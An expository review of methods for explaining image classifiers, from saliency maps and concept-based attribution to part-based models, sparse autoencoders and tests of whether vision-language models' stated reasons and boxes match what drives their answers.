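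The husky example mixes two problems. Maps may look alike for every label because the method largely ignores the label, and a better method could correct that. Classifiers A and B show only the problem that would remain, because their maps are accurate and still don't distinguish them.

Rudin also argues that every separate explanation of a complicated model must be wrong, because one that matched the model completely could replace it. This seems too strong for an occlusion map. The drop of 4 points correctly measures how much covering the region changes each classifier's output, and it misleads only someone who takes it as a full account of how the classifier decides.

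Rudin grants that saliency maps can show which parts of an image a classifier doesn't use, and Pazzani and colleagues grant that they help developers notice when a classifier relies on irrelevant regions. For the tagged horse pictures, the location was enough to reveal the problem, because nothing in an empty corner could be a good reason for the label "horse". A map is much less informative when it highlights a sensible place, which is also when it is most likely to reassure people. A dark region shows that the classifier didn't use that part of the image only if the map is faithful. The plain gradient can leave the viceroy's line dark even though the line adds a point to the score.

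### What experts say about a region

The birdwatcher whom Pazzani and colleagues recorded identifying a Bell's vireo also mentioned legs thicker than a warbler's, weak wing bars and a rather long tail. The birdwatcher then named the gray vireo as the species most likely to cause confusion and said it lacks the greenish tinge on the back, wings and tail. A radiologist in the same project drew a line where the edge of the aorta would normally run, next to what was probably an enlarged lymph node. A heat map could cover the same area but couldn't show the comparison with a healthy chest.

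Pazzani and colleagues showed 21 expert birdwatchers photographs with either a Grad-CAM map or labelled arrows like those in a field guide. The birdwatchers rated two statements from 1 to 7: that the explanation emphasised the right areas (median 7 for the arrows and 3 for the maps), and that they would recommend it for identifying the bird (median 6.5 for the arrows and 2 for the maps). Part of the gap may come from the content, since the maps marked what a network had used and the arrows marked what field guides teach.

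A second experiment removed that difference. In it, 336 students who were not expert birdwatchers learned to tell apart three pairs of similar species, such as the western grebe and Clark's grebe. Every student received the right answer after each guess. One group also saw labelled arrows, and another saw heat maps that the researchers had drawn by hand over the same features. Students moved on to the next pair once they had identified 9 of the last 10 photographs correctly.

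The group with heat maps needed about as many trials as the group with no explanation, with no significant difference for any pair. The group with labelled arrows needed significantly fewer. Perfectly placed highlighting did not measurably help the students learn. The words probably made the difference, although an arrow also marks a location more precisely than a coloured patch. A group with unlabelled arrows would have separated the two effects.

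Pazzani and colleagues have tried to produce such labels automatically. They trained a network to report features such as wing bars and bill size along with the species, and then made a separate Grad-CAM map to locate each feature. However, the map for "wing bar" shows what led the network to report a wing bar, and the species prediction may have depended on something else.

They also propose a version of the Turing test, in which an explanation succeeds if people can't distinguish it from an expert's. This is a reasonable goal for a teaching tool, but if it were used to test a classifier, a program could pass by repeating descriptions from a field guide, regardless of what the classifier had used.

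### Naming parts and concepts

The simplest addition to a heat map is the name of the highlighted part. *Part-based Quantitative Analysis for Heatmaps* (Tursun, Kalkan and colleagues, 2024) measured how well Grad-CAM maps cover each part of an object, such as its head or body, and used the language model GPT-4 to turn the scores into a written report. The median score, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.63 for a vision transformer and 0.39 for an older convolutional network. Such a report can cover thousands of pictures, too many to check by eye. But classifiers A and B would receive the same report, because "hindwing" only names a location.

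Concept-based methods look inside the network for the property it responded to. Achtibat, Dreyer and colleagues (2022), in *From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation*, start from layer-wise relevance propagation and add a switch. At a chosen layer, unit j passes to unit i the relevance

R_(i←j) = (z_ij / z_j) × δ_j × R_j,

where z_ij is what unit i contributed to unit j, z_j is the sum of all the contributions to unit j, and δ_j is 1 for the channels under study and 0 for all others. A channel is the part of a layer that produces one feature map. With a single channel switched on, the result is a saliency map for that channel alone, and the maps for all the channels add up to the ordinary one.

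A channel has no name, so the method also shows the pictures in which the channel was most relevant to the label, cropped to the relevant part. Achtibat and colleagues rank the pictures by relevance rather than activation because a channel can be very active in a picture even when the network makes little use of it.

In the researchers' example of a northern flicker, a kind of woodpecker, the ordinary map was strongest on the head, with its black eye and red stripe, but didn't show whether the colour or the shape of these features mattered. The separate maps revealed channels that the researchers named "red spot", "black eyes" and "dots". The dotted texture of the body contributed most overall, even though the ordinary map was strongest on the head.

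Another example resembles the problem of the orange and the line. Four channels in one network responded to buttons. For the label "remote control", the channels for round buttons counted in favour and the channel for keyboard layouts counted against. For "laptop computer", this was nearly reversed. An ordinary map would have merged these opposite contributions from the same part of the image. Channels for orange and for black lines could separate A from B in the same way if each property had its own channel, but Achtibat and colleagues acknowledge that a network often spreads a concept over several channels.

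The method can also trace a fault from one label to others. In a picture of a safe, the ordinary map highlighted a band across the middle that contained a faint watermark. Some of the channels behind this responded to white strokes in written characters. When Achtibat and colleagues switched off the 20 channels most relevant to the band, the network still recognised the safe, so the watermark had helped but was not decisive. One of these channels also contributed to the labels "whistle", "mop" and "can opener", whose pictures had similar watermarks. The same channel detected whiskers in pictures of pumas and threads in pictures of spiders' webs, so deleting it to remove the fault might damage good classifications.

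Achtibat and colleagues tested the explanations on people, using one classifier that relied on a thick black border around the picture and one that didn't. Participants saw an explanation and said whether the border had affected the prediction.

| Explanation | Recognised that the border mattered | Recognised that it didn't |
|---|---|---|
| Concept maps with example pictures | 89.1% | 72.6% |
| Grad-CAM | 74.9% | 52.6% |
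| Integrated gradients | 53.7% | 49.7% |

Participants with concept maps did best but rated their explanations the least clear. Those with integrated gradients did little better than guessing but were the most confident. The border was easy to point out, and everyone knew it was the suspected fault, so the experiment doesn't show that concept maps would lead people to a fault nobody had thought of.

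Fel, Picard and colleagues (2022), in *CRAFT*, find concepts without assuming that each has its own channel. Their method cuts many pictures with the same predicted label into crops and records the network's activity for each crop in a table A. It then approximates the table by a product of two smaller ones with no negative numbers:

A ≈ U Wᵀ.

Each column of W is a concept, meaning a pattern of activity that recurs across crops, and U records how much of each concept a crop contains. To measure a concept's importance, the method randomly turns the concepts up and down and observes the network's output Y. If M_i is the setting of concept i, its importance is the share of the variation that remains on average when all the other settings stay fixed:

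importance of i = E[Var(Y | all settings except M_i)] / Var(Y).

A network had labelled a picture of an astronaut on the moon "shovel". The ordinary heat map showed where the evidence was but not why it suggested a shovel. CRAFT found two influential concepts, which the researchers interpreted as dirt and ski pants. Dirt is common in pictures labelled "shovel", and people often wear ski pants when they shovel snow. The network had probably not been trained on pictures of astronauts' trousers, which may be why it treated them as ski pants.

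Fel and colleagues repeated the earlier experiment in which people studied explanations and then predicted a classifier's answers. The table gives people's accuracy with each explanation divided by their accuracy without any.

| Explanation during study | Huskies and wolves | Two plant families | Two fox species |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 1.34 | 1.10 | 0.90 |
| CRAFT, concepts only | 1.38 | 1.12 | 0.88 |
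| CRAFT, concepts and their maps | 1.53 | 1.15 | 0.87 |

Knowing what the network had detected, as well as where, clearly helped people with the huskies. It helped only a little with the leaves, since the best plain maps had already reached 1.13. The foxes remain a problem. One explanation for the failure of plain maps was that they don't show people what to look for, which CRAFT was supposed to do. But CRAFT shows example crops, and people looking at crops of two similar foxes still have to work out the difference, whereas in the grebe experiment the difference was labelled with arrows.

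People also don't always see what the crops have in common. When Fel and colleagues showed participants five crops, one of them from a different concept, machine learning experts picked out the odd one 70% of the time and laypeople 61%. Random guessing would be right 20% of the time.

### Changing one property at a time

A counterfactual explanation answers "why a viceroy and not a monarch?" with an altered picture that the classifier would label "monarch". If x is the photograph and d measures how different two pictures are, the ideal is the picture x′ that

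minimises d(x, x′) while S_monarch(x′) > S_viceroy(x′).

Without limits on what it can change, this search often finds an adversarial picture, with changes too small for anyone to see. Useful counterfactuals therefore change only things that people can name, such as whether the line is present.

This kind of edit distinguishes the first pair of classifiers. If someone paints over the line in the colour of the surrounding wing, A still gives "viceroy" 4 points and B gives it 0. Changing the orange to blue while leaving the line would have the opposite effect. Each edit removes only one property, whereas a patch over the hindwing removes both.

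*Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models* (2026) first looks for sets of concepts whose removal from the network's internal representation must change the prediction. One set for ships was "sea" and "freight", and one for frogs was "marsh" and "aquarium". The researchers then used an image generator to replace the corresponding parts of the picture with textures such as dirt or grass, and checked whether the label changed.

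The second step is necessary because a change inside the network may not correspond to any change in a real picture. Like other edits, it can produce an odd picture, such as a ship surrounded by grass, and the label may change because of the oddness. A generator may also alter more than the intended property. And an edit tests only the properties that someone thought to change, so a researcher who edited the line and the orange would never learn that the classifier used the veins.

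### Models that classify by parts

Rudin would avoid the problem by using classifiers whose calculation is the explanation. Two designs are meant to do this for images. A prototype model compares regions of the photograph with typical regions it learned from the training pictures, and adds up the similarities. A part-based model divides the object into parts and scores the evidence from each, for example "hindwing 3, forewing 1, head 0.5". The sum of the scores determines the label.

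In a vision transformer, those numbers can credit the hindwing with evidence from elsewhere, because after several rounds of attention the hindwing patches also carry information about the forewing and the background. *Keeping Parts Honest* (Tomczyk, Collyer-Hoar and Williams, November 2026) measures how much this happens. Its isolation test passes each part through the network with every other patch removed. If the evidence comes from the part, the model should still be able to classify the picture.

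The table shows accuracy on photographs of 200 bird species. For the last column, the researchers retrained the final layers with the parts kept separate.

| Model | Normal use | Each part alone | Each part alone, after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet | 82.9% | 42.6% | 54.3% |
| ProtoPFormer | 84.0% | 35.7% | 43.1% |
| ProtoViT | 82.5% | 0.7% | 15.4% |
| PDiscoFormer | 88.8% | 55.9% | 85.1% |
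| Model by Zhu and colleagues | 89.2% | 56.6% | 80.3% |

The models lost between 33 and 82 percentage points of accuracy when given parts alone, and ProtoViT fell almost to the 0.5% expected from guessing. Some of the loss may have occurred because the models had never processed a part alone. Retraining reduces this problem, and PDiscoFormer then came within 4 points of its normal accuracy, while the three prototype models stayed 29 to 67 points below theirs. PDiscoFormer's parts evidently contain most of the information needed to tell the birds apart, even though the original model didn't rely on them in isolation.

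A second test leaves the network unchanged and edits the picture. Let e_n(x) be the evidence that the model credits to part n, x_n the picture with only that part left, and x_(−n) the picture with only that part removed. The test measures

leakage = Σ_n |e_n(x_n) − e_n(x)| / Σ_n |e_n(x)|,

retained = Σ_n |e_n(x_(−n))| / Σ_n |e_n(x)|.

Suppose a model assigns 5 points to the viceroy's hindwing. If it assigns 3 when only the hindwing is visible, the leakage for this part is (5 − 3)/5, or 40%. If it assigns 4 when only the hindwing is missing, the retained evidence is 4/5, or 80%, so the missing hindwing still gets most of its usual points. Across the five models and three ways of removing pixels, leakage ranged from 8% to 52%, and retained evidence from 62% to 108%.

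The researchers' own model, IsoPartFormer, encodes each of six parts separately from beginning to end. It finds the parts without human annotations. Since some evidence lies in the relation between parts, it also processes each of the 15 possible pairs and gives each pair a score of its own. The class score is exactly the sum of the part scores and pair scores:

S = Σ_parts s_k + Σ_pairs s_uv.

The pair scores let the model represent the rule that needs both wings, which no sum of a forewing score a and a hindwing score b can do. Such a sum would have to satisfy a(1) + b(1) = 4, a(0) + b(0) = 0, a(1) + b(0) = 0 and a(0) + b(1) = 0. This is impossible, because the first two equations add up to 4 and the last two add up to 0, yet both totals contain the same four terms. The averaging rule needs no pair score, so one could in principle tell which rule a model of this kind follows.

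IsoPartFormer classified 91.9% of the birds correctly, compared with 92.6% for the same network with full attention. Its leakage is zero by design. More informatively, its reported contribution for each part had a rank correlation of 0.94 with the effect of removing that part, against at most 0.34 for the other models. On the collections of similar species, when the researchers replaced one part with the same part from another species, that part's evidence pointed to the new species in 57% to 80% of cases. The scores of the other parts hardly changed.

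In a pilot study with 33 people, participants predicted the model's decision correctly 51.5% of the time with IsoPartFormer's explanations and 38.4% with Grad-CAM's. The researchers report a significant difference only between IsoPartFormer and PDiscoFormer, so the advantage over Grad-CAM is uncertain.

The guarantee covers where the evidence comes from. If A and B were part models, both would correctly report that the hindwing contributed 4 points. Showing the hindwing next to similar ones from the training pictures gives people a hint, but they still have to guess whether the line or the orange made them similar. A part model therefore does more to make the reported locations reliable than to identify which property of the region counted.

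### Traits that nobody named in advance

A sparse autoencoder can search for properties without a list of parts or concepts. It is a small network trained to rebuild another network's activity x for each patch from a large dictionary of patterns, using only a few of them at a time:

x ≈ W f(x) + b.

The columns of W are the patterns, b is a constant, and f(x) measures how strongly each pattern is present. Nearly all the values in f(x) are zero, which makes each pattern more likely to stand for one recognisable thing. Researchers call these patterns features. Every patch has its own values, so each feature has a map of its strength across the patches.

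*Towards Open-Ended Visual Scientific Discovery with Sparse Autoencoders* (Beattie, Stevens and colleagues, 2025) applied the method to *Heliconius* butterflies. Like viceroys and monarchs, some species in this group look almost the same, and biologists have spent decades working out how to tell them apart. The study used about 24,800 photographs and DINOv3, a large vision transformer trained on images without labels, to look for features that differed between *Heliconius erato* and *Heliconius melpomene* in three pairs of subspecies that mimic each other.

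An autoencoder with thousands of features needs a ranking. For each picture, Beattie and colleagues took a feature's highest value in any patch. They then compared every picture of one subspecies with every picture of the other and counted the pairs U in which the first had the higher value. With n₁ and n₂ pictures,

selectivity = 2 × |U / (n₁ × n₂) − 0.5|.

Suppose a feature has values of 5, 4 and 1 for three viceroys, and 2 and 0 for two monarchs. The viceroy has the higher value in 5 of the 6 viceroy-monarch pairs, so the feature's selectivity is 2 × |0.83 − 0.5|, or 0.67. A feature that separates the two species perfectly has a selectivity of 1.

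Beattie and colleagues had a butterfly specialist on their team examine the five highest-ranked features for each pair. In all three pairs, the top feature matched a trait that biologists already use: the fringe of the hindwing, the shape of the rays on the hindwing, and the position of a red patch on the forewing. Across the pairs, 60% to 100% of the top five features matched known traits. For one feature, the highest-ranked picture labeled *melpomene* was actually an *erato*.

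This is the closest any of these methods has come to finding the line an expert points to on the viceroy. Given only subspecies labels, the program found small traits that separate mimics. A specialist still had to recognise what the features were, and the study tested only whether the method could rediscover known traits. In a related test on fish, the method had much more trouble with body parts that occupy few patches, so it might also struggle with a line 4 pixels wide.

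The experiment also measures something different from a saliency map. High selectivity means that a feature differs between two groups of photographs, not that any particular classifier uses it. If all the viceroys had been photographed on willow leaves, a willow feature would also rank highly. To explain a classifier, researchers would have to remove that classifier's own features one at a time and see whether the score changes.

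### Whether people understand the features

In *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026) used about 13,400 answers from 377 people to test how well people understand the features that sparse autoencoders find in six vision transformers. Participants studied an artificial image that strongly activates a feature, nine photographs that also activate it, and heat maps showing where it activates. They then either clicked where they expected the feature to appear in a new picture or described the feature in their own words.

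On the click scale, chance is 50 and the best possible score is 100. Agreement is the average similarity between different people's descriptions of the same feature, measured with a language model. Confidence is on a scale from 1 to 5.

| Model | Training | Clicks | Agreement | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B | Labels | 86.0 | 0.519 | 3.61 |
| ViT-S (smaller) | Labels | 80.3 | 0.493 | 3.43 |
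| CLIP | Pictures with captions | 79.7 | 0.440 | 3.51 |
| DINOv3 | Pictures only | 79.6 | 0.458 | 3.41 |
| SigLIP | Pictures with captions | 71.4 | 0.443 | 3.38 |
| DINOv2 | Pictures only | 71.0 | 0.433 | 3.68 |

The four newer general-purpose models all had features that were harder to understand than those of ViT-B, an ordinary classifier of the same size. People were most confident about DINOv2, whose features they located and described least consistently. In the border experiment, people were also most confident with the explanation that helped them least, integrated gradients.

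Colin and colleagues also checked whether models that use the same image regions as people have features that are easier to understand. They found almost no relationship, with a correlation of 0.14 between this agreement and the click scores. With six models, they could have detected only a very strong relationship, so the result doesn't rule out a moderate one. Compact features, which are confined to a small area, were easier to locate and describe, and the correlation between compactness and the click scores was 0.91.

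The descriptions were short, and a program scored them on how well they matched the pictures in general, so "orange butterfly wing" might score well for a feature that responds only to a black line. The study shows that people can often say roughly what a feature is, but a butterfly expert would need a stricter test.

### Words with boxes

Vision-language models seem to provide what a heat map lacks, a description in words of the feature that counted. When asked about the viceroy, such a model can write "a black line crosses the hindwing" and draw a box around the line. But this answer may not describe how the model chose the species, and most of the evidence from 2025 and 2026 suggests caution in assuming that it does.

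Chen, Li and Peng (2026), in *VIGOR*, tested whether models use the parts of an image that they mention. They collected 1,000 photographs and over 31,000 regions corresponding to words for things such as colours, textures, objects and actions. For each word, they compared the region with a map of the places that mattered inside the model. The map's strongest point lay in the right region at most 38.7% of the time, compared with 5.7% for random maps. They tested 26 open models with up to 38 billion parameters, but not the largest private ones.

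The low figure does not prove that the models ignored the right evidence. The maps that Chen and colleagues extracted to show the models' internal evidence can be as unfaithful as a classifier's. Programs also drew many of the reference regions, and in a sample of 500, people approved of the programs' choices about 83% of the time.

A model can also attend to the right region without using what is there. *Seeing Is Not Checking* (2026) examined what happens after a false statement, often a wrong colour, appears in a model's written reasoning. In one model, attention was 3.8 times as dense inside the correct box as outside it when the model later corrected the mistake, and 3.9 times as dense when it kept the mistake. In another model, the ratios were 3.1 and 1.5, so its attention did differ between the two cases.

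The box that a model draws may have little to do with its answer. *iVGR* (2026) took models trained to draw boxes or zoom in on details as they reason, and found that the skill carries over to reasoning in words alone. The boxes are therefore unnecessary for the answer, and inaccurate crops may make it worse. *Faithful Grounded Visual Reasoning via Learned Proxy-Tokens* (2026) replaced written coordinates with special symbols that point directly to parts of the image. This made the regions 9 points more accurate, but the answers were about as accurate as before. More accurate regions are useful to a reader, but if the answers stay the same, the improvement is weak evidence that the answers depend on the regions.

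Interventions give a more direct test. *On the Faithfulness of Visual Thinking* (2025) swaps the crop a model has zoomed in on for one from the wrong place, keeps the written reasoning fixed, and measures how much the answer changes. If the answer stays the same, the model didn't rely on the original crop for it. *Visually Irrelevant Hallucinations in Medical Vision-Language Models* (2026) uses a program that locates the region corresponding to each phrase in a medical report, disrupts that region, and asks the model the same question again. The researchers treat the located region as something to test, since the program can locate the wrong one.

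The 2026 paper by Gurram, Challagulla and colleagues gives its finding in its title, *Answers of vision-language models persist after lesions are erased from medical images*. If a model still reports a lesion after it is erased, a box around the original lesion can't have shown the reason for the answer. The researchers also had physicians read the images without knowing which kind of edit each one contained.

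Testing how a model responds to a change requires making the change, because the model's own prediction can be wrong. In *I Don't Miss You, but I Do*, Javadov, Schoess and von Wangenheim (2026) withheld the picture or the text from models, asked whether restoring it would change their answer, and then restored it. In 78 of 80 settings, the answers changed more often than the models had predicted. The typical rate of change was 70.1% in one task, while the typical predicted rate was at most 9.6% in every task.

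The same check would work for the viceroy. Someone could paint over the black line and ask the model again, then restore the line and change the orange. If, with the line gone, the model still labels the photograph "viceroy" and describes a black line, the description came from what the model had learned about viceroys, not from the photograph.
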